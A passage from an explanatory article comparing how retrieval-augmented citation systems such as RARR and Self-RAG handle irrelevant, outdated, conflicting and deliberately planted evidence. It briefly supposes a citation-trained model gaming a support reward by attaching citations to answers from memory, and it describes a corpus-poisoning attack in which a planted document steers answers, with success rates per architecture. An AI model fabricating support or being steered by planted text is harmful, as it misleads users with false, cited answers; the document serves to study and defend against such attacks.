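A model trained to cite may respond in very different ways, depending on its training. It might write that the sources don't give the length, but a reward for supported statements could also teach it to write an uninformative sentence about the bridge. It could also answer from memory and attach a citation anyway.

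The direct tests of a weaker search ran RARR without Wikipedia and Self-RAG with rare facts. They used different scores and conditions, so they don't show which system is more robust.

### When the evidence is irrelevant

An irrelevant search result can do more harm than no result. For example, a search for the Ellery Bridge might return a page about a different bridge that is 510 metres long.

RARR can introduce the error at the agreement check. If PaLM detects that the page is about another bridge, RARR leaves the draft unchanged. If not, RARR changes the length to 510 metres and includes the page in its report of evidence. It made a similar error when it changed a television show's channel to the one that broadcast its repeats. RARR has only one snippet for each question, so a better source cannot outweigh a bad one at this step.

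With Self-RAG, the bad page is one of five passages, and a candidate based on another passage can be chosen instead. The error gets into the answer when the model grades the bad page as relevant, or when the wrong candidate is chosen despite a low relevance score. The user then sees 510 metres with a citation. Self-RAG has more chances than RARR to find a good source, but it has no earlier draft to revert to.

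A model trained to cite reads all the passages together, so it can detect that four are about the Ellery Bridge and one is not. But it may not make that comparison, and the user cannot tell from the answer whether it did.

### When sources are outdated or disagree

Suppose the county extended the bridge from 380 to 395 metres in 2024, but the search returns only an older survey. The evidence is then out of date before any model reads it, so all three designs can answer 380 metres and cite the survey accurately. The survey's date is the user's only sign that the answer may be wrong.

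If the generator's answer accounted for the extension and gave 395 metres, RARR would probably change it to the old figure, whereas a system that only attaches citations would leave the correct one.

The checker's own knowledge can also be out of date. In tests by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.1 flagged 75.9% of the valid references for papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41.1% for older papers. Most of the models they tested were much more likely to flag papers published after their training data ended. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which had more recent training data, were about as accurate on the new papers as on the old ones. A checker that relies on memory may therefore flag the newest information most often.

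If the search finds both surveys, a good answer would give the new length and mention the old one, but RARR is unlikely to produce it. Its three attempts at writing questions could yield two questions about the length, each leading to a different survey. The first edit would then change the draft to 395 metres and the second would change it back to 380. The figure the user sees depends on the order of the questions, even though the report may include both surveys.

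Self-RAG writes a separate candidate sentence from each survey and can correctly grade both as fully supported. It then chooses between them largely by how probable and useful the model scores each one. This could easily favour the old figure, which probably appeared more often in the model's training data. The user sees one length and one citation, and nothing shows that the sources disagreed.

A model that reads both surveys at once can more easily explain the extension. But a simple support reward gives full credit for either figure with the matching citation, so it does not train the model to mention the other figure. A rubric like those used for DR Tulu could reward an answer that explains the disagreement.

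A system's confidence isn't a dependable way to detect poor evidence and decide when to warn the user or search again. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) reports that more accurate systems are usually less uncertain on a benchmark called URAG, but that this pattern can fail to hold when the search returns noisy results.

### When someone plants a false document

Someone who can edit a wiki or upload files to a shared collection can add a document designed to make a system give a particular wrong answer. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested how four ways of using retrieved text handle a single planted document. All four used GPT-5-mini and the same 921 factual questions. For every question, an ordinary search could find a passage with the right answer.

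The simplest system searched once and read ten passages together. The second was an agent that could search again for more evidence. In the third, a separate copy of the model read each of the ten passages, and the copies then debated the answer. The fourth wrote code to work through every passage from the relevant Wikipedia articles, typically about 2,600 passages.

| System | Correct without the planted document | Attack success | Wrong answers with the planted document |
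|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 92.0% | 81.9% | 668 of 921 |
| Agent | 92.4% | 43.8% | 270 of 921 |
| Debate | 56.6% | 45.5% | 14 of 921 |
| Code over many passages | 91.5% | 24.4% | 269 of 921 |

The attack success rate covers only questions that the system answered correctly without the planted document. The rate varies widely between systems built on the same model, so it depends heavily on how a system processes its evidence.

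The attack success rate poorly describes what a user would see, because it appears to count many answers that gave both the right and the planted answer without choosing between them. The debate system did this for 52.2% of the questions and reached no answer for another 19.4%, so it was rarely plainly wrong but often useless. The agent gave both answers for 18.2% of the questions, and the system that worked through many passages did so for only 1.5%. These last two systems gave almost exactly the same number of wrong answers, although their attack success rates are very different.

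Korn's version of the debate system differed from the original and failed to answer many questions even without an attack, so its results may understate what debate can do. It also took 259 of the experiment's 359 hours of computing, partly because the copies of the model ran one after another. The agent seems to make better use of computing time. It took a median of 11.0 seconds, compared with 6.4 for the single search, and gave 60% fewer wrong answers.

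Korn also tried a passage that contradicted the right answer, which is closer to an honest mistake in a collection. When the search returned this passage, it misled the single-search system on 49.3% of the questions the system could otherwise answer, but the agent on only 14.9%. Looking for more evidence protected the agent much better against ordinary errors than against a document designed to mislead. For every system except debate, most of the designed document's extra effect came from its persuasiveness rather than from the search finding it more often.

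The system that read about 2,600 passages may have done well because it compared them carefully, or because the planted document was a small part of what it read. Korn's experiment cannot separate these explanations. *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that extra passages alone are enough. In its tests on older models, surrounding one adversarial passage with unaltered ones did not easily reduce its effect. Telling the models to be sceptical helped slightly.

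Korn did not test RARR or Self-RAG, but their designs suggest where each would be weak. If the planted document ranks first for one of RARR's questions, it becomes the only evidence for that question, and RARR may edit a correct draft to match it. The user would then see a false answer with a source attached. Self-RAG would write candidates from the other passages as well as the planted one, but it grades each sentence only against the passage it came from. A sentence that repeats the planted document accurately can therefore get the highest grade for support. Neither system compares sources before it accepts a claim, so both could be about as vulnerable as the single search.

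Gao and colleagues point out that users can restrict RARR's search to a collection they trust. This keeps out unreliable websites, but it does not help if an attacker can add a document to that collection, which is the situation Korn tested.
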